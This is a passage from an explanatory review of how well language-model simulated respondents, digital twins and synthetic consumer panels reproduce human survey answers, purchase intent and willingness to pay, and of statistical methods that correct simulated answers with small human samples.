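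The choice of questions probably explains much of the apparent conflict between Park's and Peng's results. Park's interviews covered politics, religion, work and family, which are also the main subjects of the General Social Survey. Peng's twins had to predict opinions about hiring software from personality tests. Park's twins also did poorly on the economic games, which were less closely related to the interviews. The newer model is unlikely to explain the difference, because interviews improved accuracy by about nine points compared with demographics for both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5.

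### What each extra detail adds

Researchers at Prolific tested increasingly detailed personas on 996 Americans, who completed a survey on political and consumer topics and an interview with an AI moderator. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports how far each simulation's percentages were from the human percentages, which tests accuracy for the whole sample rather than for each simulated person.

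In the baseline, the model estimated what percentage of people would choose each option without using any personal information. Simulating all 996 people from their demographics roughly tripled the error because the personas kept giving stereotyped answers. Adding the interview transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the simulation was still less accurate than the baseline.

Asking the model for the probability of each option, instead of one answer per persona, helped more, reducing the error by 35 to 48 percent. Where personas had tripled the error, even a 48 percent reduction would leave it at about one and a half times its original size. No method was as accurate as a second sample of people. The method that was worst at reproducing the percentages was among the best at identifying the most popular answer, so a vendor could make it look good by reporting only the second result.

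Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, used much shorter interviews to predict answers to a psychological questionnaire. They interviewed 19 staff members of after-school programmes for 15 to 25 minutes, and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict their answers to 15 statements about why they exercise. Interviews improved the match between predicted and actual answers more than demographics did.

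The correlations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.73, but prompts with no personal information also produced correlations in this range. Most people agree that they value the benefits of exercise, and few say they exercise because others tell them to. A model can produce a fairly high correlation by predicting these common answers, without distinguishing one staff member from another.

The models' answers varied much less than people's, and the errors were largest on statements about feeling ashamed, restless or like a failure. Personal information brought the questionnaire's overall score for self-motivation closer to the human score only for Claude. The study included 19 people, so these results are suggestive at best.

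### When a twin might be worth the cost

The case for using twins is strongest when the new questions are close to what the same person has already discussed at length. Under these conditions, Park and colleagues' best twins matched 73 percent of answers without any training on other people's answers to the questions. The researchers warn that an interview about fashion would do little to help predict answers about exercise.

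Good twins are expensive to make, partly because participants have to be paid. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 for the 1,052 people in the final sample. Morris and colleagues estimate that the same money would pay for nearly 15,000 ordinary survey interviews on Verasight's panel. Shorter interviews might reduce the cost. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so the shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the gain over demographics. But a real 24-minute interview might produce different material from a shortened transcript.

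People also have to agree to be copied. Park's interviewer asked about illness, debt, arrests and drug use, and replacing the names in such a transcript does not make it anonymous. The researchers told participants about the plan to build models that simulate them. They also warned that privacy was not certain and that later models might infer more from the same words. Participants have 25 years in which they can ask for their data to be removed. They agreed only to academic use, so a company that wants copies of its customers has to interview them itself and get their consent.

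For a single question, asking customers directly is cheaper and more accurate than using twins. Twins make more sense when a company has many related questions and cannot keep going back to the same people, but it would still need to ask some of those people again to check the twins' answers.

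## Do simulated consumers predict how people respond to products and messages?

A company planning a new toothpaste can measure demand for it in three ways. Stated purchase intent is how likely people say they are to buy it, usually on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would pay for it, or the extra amount they would pay for a feature such as fluoride. Actual purchases are what people buy with their own money.

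What people say they would buy, what they choose in a survey, and what they actually buy can differ widely. Suppose 100 people see a description of a toothpaste priced at $4. Sixty say they would probably buy it, 35 choose it over their usual brand in a survey that shows both prices, and 12 buy it once it is in the shops. A simulation that predicts 60 buyers matches the first survey, but a company that used it as a sales forecast would make five times as much toothpaste as people buy.

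Most tests of simulated consumers use stated intent or willingness to pay, partly because a product that has not been launched has no sales.

### How a written reaction becomes a rating

Models that have to give a number from 1 to 5 tend to choose the middle of the scale. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tried to solve this with semantic similarity rating, which works as follows:

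1. The model receives a persona and a product description and writes a short answer to the question of how likely it is to buy the product.
2. An embedding model, which is a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts the answer into such a list, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The embedding model also converts five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The statement for 1 might be "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it."
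4. Software calculates the cosine similarity between the answer and each statement. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.
5. The software turns the five similarities into a probability for each rating.

The last step uses this formula:

probability of a rating = (its similarity − lowest similarity) / sum of these differences for all five ratings

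For example, the answer "I'd probably buy it, the price isn't too bad" might produce these figures:

| Rating | Similarity | Less the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 42.9% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 28.6% |

The differences add up to 0.70, and the mean rating is 3.93. Without subtracting the lowest similarity, the mean would be 3.38. The subtraction matters even more in practice, because Maier and colleagues found that an answer's similarities to opposite statements are nearly equal. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would be almost equally likely.

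As a side effect, one rating always gets a probability of zero. The researchers averaged the results from six sets of reference statements, which softens this effect when the rating that gets zero differs between sets.

### The Colgate study

Maier and colleagues, who work at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tested the method on 57 surveys with 9,300 US participants. Each survey asked 150 to 400 people about one hypothetical personal care product. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer as these participants, giving the models details such as age, gender and income where the surveys had recorded them.

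The researchers measured whether the simulation ranked the products as people did. They correlated the simulated and human average ratings across the 57 products and divided the result by a ceiling for human agreement. They estimated the ceiling by repeatedly splitting each survey's participants into random halves and correlating the two halves' average ratings. They call this test-retest reliability, but it compares different people, whereas Park and colleagues asked the same people twice.

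They also measured how closely the percentages for each rating matched. For each point on the scale, they compared the share of people who answered at or below it with the share of simulated respondents who did. The similarity score is 1 minus the largest gap. If 30 percent of people and 42 percent of simulated respondents answer 3 or lower, and no other point has a larger gap, the score is 0.88.

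| Method | Share of ranking ceiling, GPT-4o | Share of ranking ceiling, Gemini | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 82% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Model writes an answer, then rates it | 85% | 92% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The method mainly made the percentage of respondents giving each answer more realistic. When the models gave plain numbers, they nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5, but the models still ranked products fairly well. The paper's headline similarity figure, above 0.85, applies only to GPT-4o.

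The 90 percent score corresponds to a correlation of 0.72 with the human averages, which accounts for about half of the variation between products. If both sets of averages follow a bell curve, the simulation would rank two randomly chosen products the same way as the human survey about 76 percent of the time.

Decision trees trained on half of the surveys reached 65 percent of the ceiling on the other half, compared with 88 percent for semantic similarity rating. In the studies of digital twins, by contrast, ordinary statistical methods did as well or better. But the trees received only each product's category, price tier and source, along with the participants' demographics, whereas the language models saw the whole product description. A new product's appeal depends heavily on those details.

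The results may not carry over to other surveys. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and chose the two models after trying several others. Cummins's experiments showed that the version that does best on one dataset can do much worse on another. The study also used people's stated intent as its benchmark, so it does not show whether simulated consumers can predict sales.

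### Accurate percentages without a useful ranking

In another run, the researchers left all demographic details out of Gemini's prompt. The similarity of the percentages rose to 0.91, but the ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent of the ceiling with the best of the six sets of reference statements. Averaged over all six sets, the score was 15.5 percent of the ceiling. The underlying correlation was 0.14, which means the simulation would order two products correctly about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

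The percentages could match so well because people rated nearly all the products similarly, with an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation between products of only 0.1 to 0.2. A program that gave every product the same mix of 4s and 5s would closely match most of the surveys but be useless for choosing between products. A vendor's chart of matching percentages is therefore weak evidence that its simulation can identify the best product.

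When the models were given demographics, their average ratings varied more between products than the human averages did, mainly because the models rated unattractive products lower. Maier and colleagues suggest this could be an advantage, since people in surveys tend to be too positive. The models could also be exaggerating the differences between products, and only sales data could show which explanation is right.

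### Willingness to pay

People find it hard to state what a feature is worth to them, so market researchers often use conjoint analysis. Participants choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature and each dollar affects their choices. Then:

willingness to pay for a feature = effect of the feature / effect of a one-dollar price cut

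Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) simulated consumers with OpenAI's GPT models in *Using LLMs for Market Research*. In a pilot, fluoride had an effect of 1.647 on the model's choice of toothpaste and a one-dollar price cut had an effect of 0.484, which implies a willingness to pay 1.647 / 0.484 = $3.40 for fluoride. An earlier study of people had found $3.27. The match was worse for deodorant without aluminium, where the model's choices implied a premium of $0.91, compared with $1.97 for people.

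The close match on toothpaste did not hold in Brand and colleagues' main studies. They ran five new surveys, in which about 300 people made 12 choices each, and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of choices. When they added flavours and more brand combinations, the model's value for fluoride rose to $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates for laptop storage and memory were closer to the human ones, at between 64 and 90 percent of them. But its responses favoured a Microsoft Surface over a MacBook, when people preferred the MacBook. They also implied that a built-in projector added about $1,074 to a laptop's value, roughly three times the human figure, and that pancake-flavoured toothpaste had a positive value, although people would have needed a discount of about $7 to choose it over mint.

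Training the model further on an earlier human survey improved its estimates for new features in the same category. After training on answers about ordinary toothpaste, its estimate for pancake flavour was −$2.40, which has the right sign but is too small. Training on ordinary laptops brought its estimate for the projector close to the human one, but the same training made its estimates for tablets worse on brand, storage and memory. Without any extra training, GPT-4o's estimate for the projector was about $333, also close to the human figure, so some of the errors may shrink with better models.

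The simulation also exaggerated the effect of income. The table shows how much customers would pay for each extra gigabyte of memory:

| Household income | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | $17.80 | −$4.40 |
| Over $150,000 | $19.40 | $99.60 |

Simulated lower-income customers rejected both laptops in 95 percent of choices, compared with 49 percent for real people. A manufacturer that used these data might give up on a market that barely differs from the wealthy one. Adding income and gender to the training data did not make the model's differences between groups realistic.

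In October 2025, Brand and colleagues described their estimates as realistic and comparable to those from human studies. In April 2026, they revised the abstract to say that the estimates are sometimes comparable but often inaccurate, and in some cases have the wrong sign. They now recommend language models as a supplement to human studies and find the most reliable gains where a company already has survey data from the same category and population.

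*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) predicts how much people would want to be paid to give up digital and traditional goods. Including details beyond demographics made the predictions significantly more accurate, but accuracy varied between goods and between groups of people.

### When a new price changes more than the price

Companies often want to know how demand would change if they raised a price and everything else stayed the same. In an experiment with people, the researcher sets the price at random, so it is unrelated to a participant's income or the price of rival products. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found that changing the price in a prompt also changes how a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves unspecified.

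One study used GPT-4o mini to simulate shoppers for 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

These details often go together in real life. If a can of cola costs twice as much as usual, the shop may be in an airport, where rival drinks are expensive too. But if the manufacturer has raised its price, customers are still in their usual shops, where rival drinks may cost the same as before. The prompt "The cola costs $4. Would you buy it?" does not specify why the price is high, and the correct prediction depends on the reason.

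Gui and Toubia compared the simulation with a survey of 991 US adults. The share of people who said they would buy fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated share first rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. A company using the simulation could conclude that raising a low price would increase demand.

Adding demographics to the prompt improved the result but did not fix it. Stating the competing price created a new problem, because simulated shoppers in the Coca-Cola example bought the drink if it cost no more than the rival product and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice a rival's price, or they have other reasons for their choice. As the number of personal characteristics in the prompt rose from 14 to 30, the predictions first became more accurate and then less accurate.

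A better remedy was to tell the model that it was predicting answers to a survey in which each customer saw one randomly chosen price. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in the share of buyers from 53 to 40 percentage points. Across the GPT models that Gui and Toubia tested, the reduction in error ranged from 1 percent to more than 60 percent.

An error of 40 points is still very large. A program that always predicted that half of people would buy could be off by at most 50 points, and GPT-4o mini with the original prompt was off by more than that on average. Training the model on the human survey reduced the error much more. When Gui and Toubia trained it on three groups of products, such as drinks and snacks, and tested it on a fourth, the error fell to 11 points with the revised prompt. This approach requires surveying people, and the error is again measured against what they said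 they would buy.

### Coffee habits and invented drinks

For Morris and Leff (2025), in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, the test case was coffee. They surveyed 1,519 US adults on Verasight's panel and had GPT-5 answer as each of them, using demographic details. The average error was 19.8 points:

| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
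| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
| Know the brand Starbucks | 91% | 100% |
| Know the brand Dunkin' | 87% | 100% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |

The simulation also overestimated awareness of Peet's Coffee, a less widely known chain, by 25.5 points.

Morris and Leff then described six invented autumn drinks and asked which one people would most like to buy. Four of the drinks got between 18 and 21 percent each, but in the simulation 66 percent chose "Autumn Ember", a pumpkin latte with a toasted marshmallow topping. Rerunning such a simulation would be a poor way to check its accuracy, because the simulated surveys about plant-based meat agreed with one another far better than with people's answers.

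Adding each person's coffee habits to the persona reduced the error on the drinks from 18 to 11 points, and on a question about Starbucks' prices from 20 to 9. However, none of the simulated answers was that Starbucks charged about the same as other chains.

Morris and Leff also tested the Net Promoter Score, a common measure of loyalty. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a brand, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. The simulated scores for four brands were all too low, by 18 points on average, even though the model overstated how much coffee people drink.

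These results cover one product category. Morris and Leff also collected only one answer per persona, a method that did badly in tests by Jang and colleagues and by Prolific, so a better simulation might have smaller errors.

Consumer questions still look harder to simulate than political ones. In the later Verasight test, which used GPT-5.2 and questions from outside researchers, Morris and Leff found an average error of 12.1 points on politics, 23.4 on health care and 14.5 overall. The error was 27 points on a question about whether customer service was getting better or worse.

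Some questions in the same test, such as "Which of these brands have you bought?", let people select several answers. GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of the 77 options on these questions, including four that more than 30 percent of people chose. Morris and Leff advise against simulating answers to these questions at all.

### Choosing which customers to target

Market researchers also use surveys to find the group most likely to respond to a product or campaign. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this kind of decision on social attitudes and values. They used two Claude and two Llama models to simulate respondents and compared them with Americans in the General Social Survey and people from 63 countries in the World Values Survey.

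They also built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the language models at best tied with the table at predicting individual answers. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The simulations made the gaps between groups two to four times as large as they were among people. A team relying on them would have targeted the wrong group in half of the American cases and up to 72 percent of the international ones. On the World Values Survey, the simulations showed a division between groups that did not exist among people in up to 41 percent of cases. In one American example, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulation. A bank using that result might design separate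 campaigns for liberals and conservatives even though political views have little to do with customers' confidence in banks.

Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. The study did not include consumer products, but Brand and colleagues' results on income show the same kind of error with laptops.

### Which message will work best?

An advertiser with ten slogans may only need to know which one persuades people most. This is easier than predicting how many people will buy, because an error that affects every slogan equally does not change their ranking.

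In a *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict how people respond to messages, using 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 US participants. In such experiments, randomly chosen groups read different messages and answer the same questions. The effect of a message is the difference between one group's answers and another's. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as hypothetical respondents who had read each message, and calculated the same differences.

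*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between 476 simulated effects and the real ones, as good as or better than human forecasters achieved. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results.

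However, the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. An advertiser who used these predictions to plan a test with real customers would recruit only about a quarter of the people needed.

Dividing every prediction by two would help in this case, but the right divisor varies. Park and colleagues' interview twins exaggerated experimental effects about fivefold. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and thinks the best use is in pilot studies to choose which messages to test in full.

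Results from other collections of experiments are more mixed. Gui and Toubia cite a study in which simulations reproduced only about half of the effects in 11 behavioural economics experiments. *The AI interviewer* cites a test of GPT-4 on 154 psychology experiments, in which the model recovered 76 percent of main effects but 47 percent of interactions. A main effect is the average effect on everyone, while an interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a slogan about low prices attracts new customers but not existing ones. Simulations are therefore less reliable for predicting which message suits which customers than for predicting which message works best overall.

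*The AI interviewer* also cites a test on real behaviour, in which a language model correctly predicted about 78 percent of the results of 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary settings. Many of these experiments come from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included the results.

Training language models on past experiments can improve their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the match with people's answers in entirely new studies by 36 percent.

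### Familiar products and new ones

The products in the Colgate study were new, but people have long discussed toothpaste and similar goods in reviews and online forums. Maier and colleagues think this is probably why their method worked, and they do not expect it to work for products that the training text rarely covers. The errors on pancake toothpaste, laptop projectors and autumn drinks suggest that unusual features can make predictions less accurate even in a familiar category.

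Simulated consumers can also be inaccurate when the product is familiar. Few products get more attention online than coffee, yet GPT-5 did not simulate anyone who never drinks it. This may be because coffee drinkers write about coffee much more than other people do.

The alternatives to simulation are also weaker for a new product. A company can forecast sales of an existing brand from past sales, but a new brand has none. Lee (2025) found in *Generative Brand Choice* that language models had the greatest advantage over other prediction models when a brand was new. Simulated consumers may therefore be most useful for new products, even though their answers are least reliable there.

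The consultancy BCG, which promotes simulated panels, recommends them for predicting the effect of price changes and testing marketing claims, but says that traditional research will remain the main way to assess a radically new product. An article published by AAPOR is more sceptical about using language models to study prices. It compares a real pricing study for a premium brand sold in warehouse clubs with what a language model could produce without data, and concludes that the model could not replace the study.

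A more modest use is to discard weak ideas before testing the rest with people. Suppose a company drops the lower-scoring half of its ideas after a simulation. If the simulated and human ratings correlate at 0.72, as in the Colgate study, an idea that people would rank above 90 percent of the others has about a 9 percent chance of being dropped. At 0.14, the correlation in the run without demographics, the chance is about 43 percent. The company cannot tell from the simulated answers which correlation applies. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users*, argue that a company needs real customers' answers to the question at hand before it can trust a simulated panel, and even more data to correct one.

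## Can a small human sample correct simulated answers?

A company with answers from a few hundred real customers can compare them with simulated answers and, if the two look similar, trust the simulation on other questions. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this heuristic validation. The company can also use the human answers to measure the simulation's error on the question it cares about and remove that error from the result. They call this statistical calibration.

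### What each approach assumes

Heuristic validation assumes that if a simulation matched people's answers to some questions, it will match their answers to others. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions that would justify replacing human answers with simulated ones.

One condition is that the model's training text did not include the questions. Researchers rarely check this. In a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one used novel scenarios.

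The other condition is that the model's errors do not bias the estimate the researcher wants. Errors that cancel out in an overall average, as in the earlier examples about political parties, can still distort the difference between groups.

Even small labelling errors can make confidence intervals unreliable. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) created artificial data in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly. When they used these labels in a regression, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Researchers can confirm that errors are harmless only by collecting human answers to the same question, and once they have those answers, they have little need to rely on the simulation alone.

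Statistical calibration requires human answers from a random sample of the population that the simulated profiles describe, and a model that was not trained on those answers. The model does not have to be accurate. Hullman and colleagues consider heuristic validation good enough for exploratory work, such as choosing which study designs to try on people, but not for confirming a finding.

### How rectification works

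Rectification uses a small human sample to estimate and remove the error of simulated answers. For an average or a percentage, the calculation is:

corrected mean = simulated mean over all profiles + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its customers would buy a new product:

1. A model answers as 10,000 customers, using their profiles, and 60 percent say they would buy it.
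2. The company asks a random sample of 200 real customers, and 50 percent say they would.
3. The model answers as each of these 200 people, using the same kind of profile and the same prompt, and 58 percent say they would.
4. The average gap is 50 − 58 = −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52 percent.

The estimate is two points higher than the human result because the model predicted 58 percent for the people in the sample but 60 percent for customers in general. This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few likely buyers.

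The model's overall overstatement of interest does not affect the result. If it overstated everyone's interest by another ten points, the simulated figures would be 70 and 68 percent, and the corrected estimate would still be 52. The model only has to distinguish more likely buyers from less likely ones.

If the model is bad at this, the two-point adjustment is mostly noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ, to an earlier method called prediction-powered inference:

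corrected mean = human mean + λ × (simulated mean over all profiles − simulated mean in the human sample)

In the example, a weight of 0 ignores the simulation and gives 50 percent, while a weight of 1 uses it fully and gives 52 percent. The method sets the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible, based on how well the simulated answers track the human ones. With a reasonably large human sample, the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human answers alone.

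Egami and colleagues developed a similar method, design-based supervised learning, for studies in which a model labels every document and experts label only some. The researcher must know each document's chance of going to an expert, and that chance must be above zero. In a survey, the method lets a company interview some groups at a higher rate than others. If it interviews one in ten rural customers and one in 50 urban ones, the gap between a customer's real and simulated answers counts ten times for rural customers and 50 times for urban ones. For an average from a simple random sample, the correction is the same as prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1.

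*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the basic idea to the difference estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics that is older than language models.

### How much precision it adds

The variance of the corrected mean measures how much it would change from one sample to another. With N simulated profiles and n human answers, it is:

variance = λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n

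With very many profiles, the first term is close to zero. The best weight is then the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones, which leaves:

variance = Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people. The corrected estimate is as precise as a survey of n / (1 − ρ²) people, a number called the effective sample size. For 200 human answers, it is:

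| Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |

The correlation was 0.20 for the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested, which would make a sample of 200 people only as informative as one of 208. Park and colleagues' interview twins reached 0.57 on survey questions, which would raise that figure to 296, but the company would also need an interview for every profile in the large simulated sample. Demographic details are available for millions of people, but they usually predict individual answers poorly.

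A fixed weight of 1 can make the estimate worse. If the human and simulated answers have equal variance and correlate at 0.3, the variance of the gap between them is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 times the variance of the human answers. The estimate from the 200 people would then be only as precise as one from 143 people without the simulated answers.

### A test with 100 human answers

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on a US diet survey and two questions from Pew's panel. In the diet survey, about 8,500 people were asked what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers estimated average calorie intake. The Pew questions asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' and to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions.

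The researchers simulated answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and corrected the results with 100 human answers. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true mean, and the gain in effective sample size compared with the 100 human answers alone:

| Method | Error, uncorrected | Error, weight of 1 | Error, best weight | Gain, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
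| Training on the survey's earlier rounds | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training on other Pew questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Demographics in the prompt | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

The correction greatly reduced the error, but mostly because it used answers from 100 people. A 6.9 percent gain in effective sample size makes the typical sampling error only about 3 percent smaller, so the human answers alone would have been almost as accurate. The best weights for the simulated answers were also low, averaging 0.15 for the diet survey, 0.3 for the question on living standards and 0.05 for the one on the Supreme Court, where the simulation barely affected the result. With a weight of 1, all four methods made the estimate less precise than the human answers alone, reducing the effective sample size by 32 to 43 percent on average.

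The largest average gain for any method on a single survey was 14 percent, for personas in the diet survey. Gains shrank as the researchers raised the number of human answers from 50 to 200.

### Should human answers train the model or correct it?

A researcher can also train the model on human answers, but cannot then use the same answers to measure the gaps between simulated and human answers. The model will predict the people it was trained on unusually well, so the gaps will look smaller than they are for everyone else.

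Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between training and correction in five ways and repeated each split 100 times. The error was lowest when 200 answers went to training and 800 to correction. Using more answers for training tended to increase precision, but also increased the error and made the results less predictable. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction, unless the main aim is a model that can answer follow-up questions.

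The exact split may not apply elsewhere, since it comes from one survey and older models. Other studies would still need to keep some human answers out of training to measure the trained model's remaining error.

### Are the gains worth the trouble?

Larger studies have also found modest gains. Hullman and colleagues cite one in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

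Wei and Zhu tested 83 measures of opinion and health from two US surveys, using more than three million census survey records as profiles for each. For averages, the best language models raised the effective sample size by 2.8 percent on opinions and 2.6 percent on health. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys raised it by 7.5 and 12.2 percent. Language models are most useful for new questions, because they need no earlier answers. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 of them.

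A gain of 3 percent on a survey of 1,000 people is worth 30 interviews, or less than $150 at the price Morris and colleagues give for Verasight's panel. The analyst's time spent on rectification would probably cost more. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the error reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone. For cheap online surveys, the researcher often would be. Rectification is easier to justify when each interview is expensive, as in some health research.

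A company with many questions can gain more by varying how many people answer each one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, assign more people to questions where more variance remains after the correction. If all answers cost the same and one question has four times as much remaining variance as another, it gets twice as many respondents. A model trained on past surveys predicts the remaining variance from the question's wording, before anyone answers it.

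In tests on digital twins and a US election survey, this method reduced the average squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent, respectively, compared with an ordinary human survey of the same size. Rectification without the reallocation reduced it by only 3.6 and 1.5 percent. The best weight on the simulation was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of the 133 in the other.

A riskier method is to count the simulation as extra respondents. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compares the average accuracy of 16 models with that of small random samples of people. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 the best. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. If the company in the earlier example counts its simulation as 23 people, the combined estimate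 is:

(200 × 50 + 23 × 60) / 223 ≈ 51 percent

Combining a small human sample with simulated answers could raise the effective sample size from 200 to 223, but it does not remove the simulation's bias. It reduces the average error across many questions but can increase the error on a particular one. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so the method suits a long questionnaire better than a single important decision.

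### Trust, correct or abandon

Tigre and Souto propose a procedure for deciding what to do with a simulated consumer panel. They distinguish panels that contain the wrong people from panels that give the wrong answers for the right people. Weighting can help with the first problem but not with the second, as in the earlier example of a new tax.

The procedure has three checks:

| Check | Continue | Abandon |
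|---|---|---|
| Effective size of the panel after weighting it to match real customers | Over 10% of its original size | Under 1% |
| Agreement between different models on how customer groups rank (rank correlation) | Over 0.80 | Under 0.50 |
| Difference in real answers for each one-point difference in simulated answers, within each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Opposite sign |

Results in between warrant caution or correction. The first two checks can give a company reason to abandon a simulation, but they are never enough to justify trusting it because they don't use human answers.

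Agreement between models is a weak check on accuracy. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, when the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time. The last check can also miss a constant error, because a simulation that rates every product one point too high still has a slope of 1.

Tigre and Souto do not apply the thresholds consistently either. In their hypothetical example of a cleaning product, they abandon the simulation for rural women over 55 because the slope is 0.48. In their test of digital twins on grocery prices, they choose to correct the simulated answers for high-income shoppers, even though the slopes are lower, at 0.21 to 0.28. The same twins had passed for the full sample, with slopes of 0.80 to 0.93. This difference is good evidence that a company should repeat the checks for each group it wants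 to target.

This framework accounts for people who do not respond. The company needs a list of everyone it invited, with their characteristics and simulated answers, and a record of who replied. It uses a statistical model to predict each person's answer, with the simulated answer as one input. It then corrects the average prediction using the model's errors for people who replied, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to reply. A company that buys 200 interviews from a panel usually doesn't have a list of everyone invited.

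Tigre and Souto tested this by hiding some of the answers in real datasets. In one, Americans had rated the two main parties from 0 to 100. When the chance of a missing answer depended only on recorded characteristics, the average error was at most 0.03 points. When it depended on the answer itself, the error was between 5 and 6 points, and the 95 percent confidence intervals almost never contained the true average. If people who like a product are more likely to answer a survey about it, and recorded characteristics don't explain the difference, the correction will not remove the resulting bias.

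### What a correction cannot do

Rectification moves a simulation towards the human sample, so faults in that sample carry over. If some respondents in an opt-in panel give false answers, the corrected estimate will reflect them. Wei and Zhu note that the method does not by itself correct for groups that a survey misses or that decline to take part.

Each new question normally needs new human answers, because a model can be eight points too high on one product and five too low on the next. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, partly avoid this need by using the errors on past questions to shift and widen the estimated range for a new one. If a simulation was between 2 and 12 points too high on 90 percent of past questions, a new result of 60 percent becomes a range of 48 to 58 percent, plus an allowance for sampling error.

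This method works if the new question is like a random draw from the same set as the past questions. In a test on Americans' feelings towards political and social groups, with 33 earlier ratings as the past questions, the adjusted ranges contained the true averages about as often as intended. Ranges that treated the simulated answers as real were too narrow and missed the true averages. A company that has tested dozens of ordinary toothpastes might use the method for another ordinary toothpaste, but not for a pancake-flavoured one.

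A correction for the whole population can also worsen the estimate for a group. Suppose a simulation is right about women and 20 points too high for men, and the population is half women. The overall correction subtracts 10 points from everyone, so the estimate for women becomes 10 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues saw this in the diet survey, where the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they list but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

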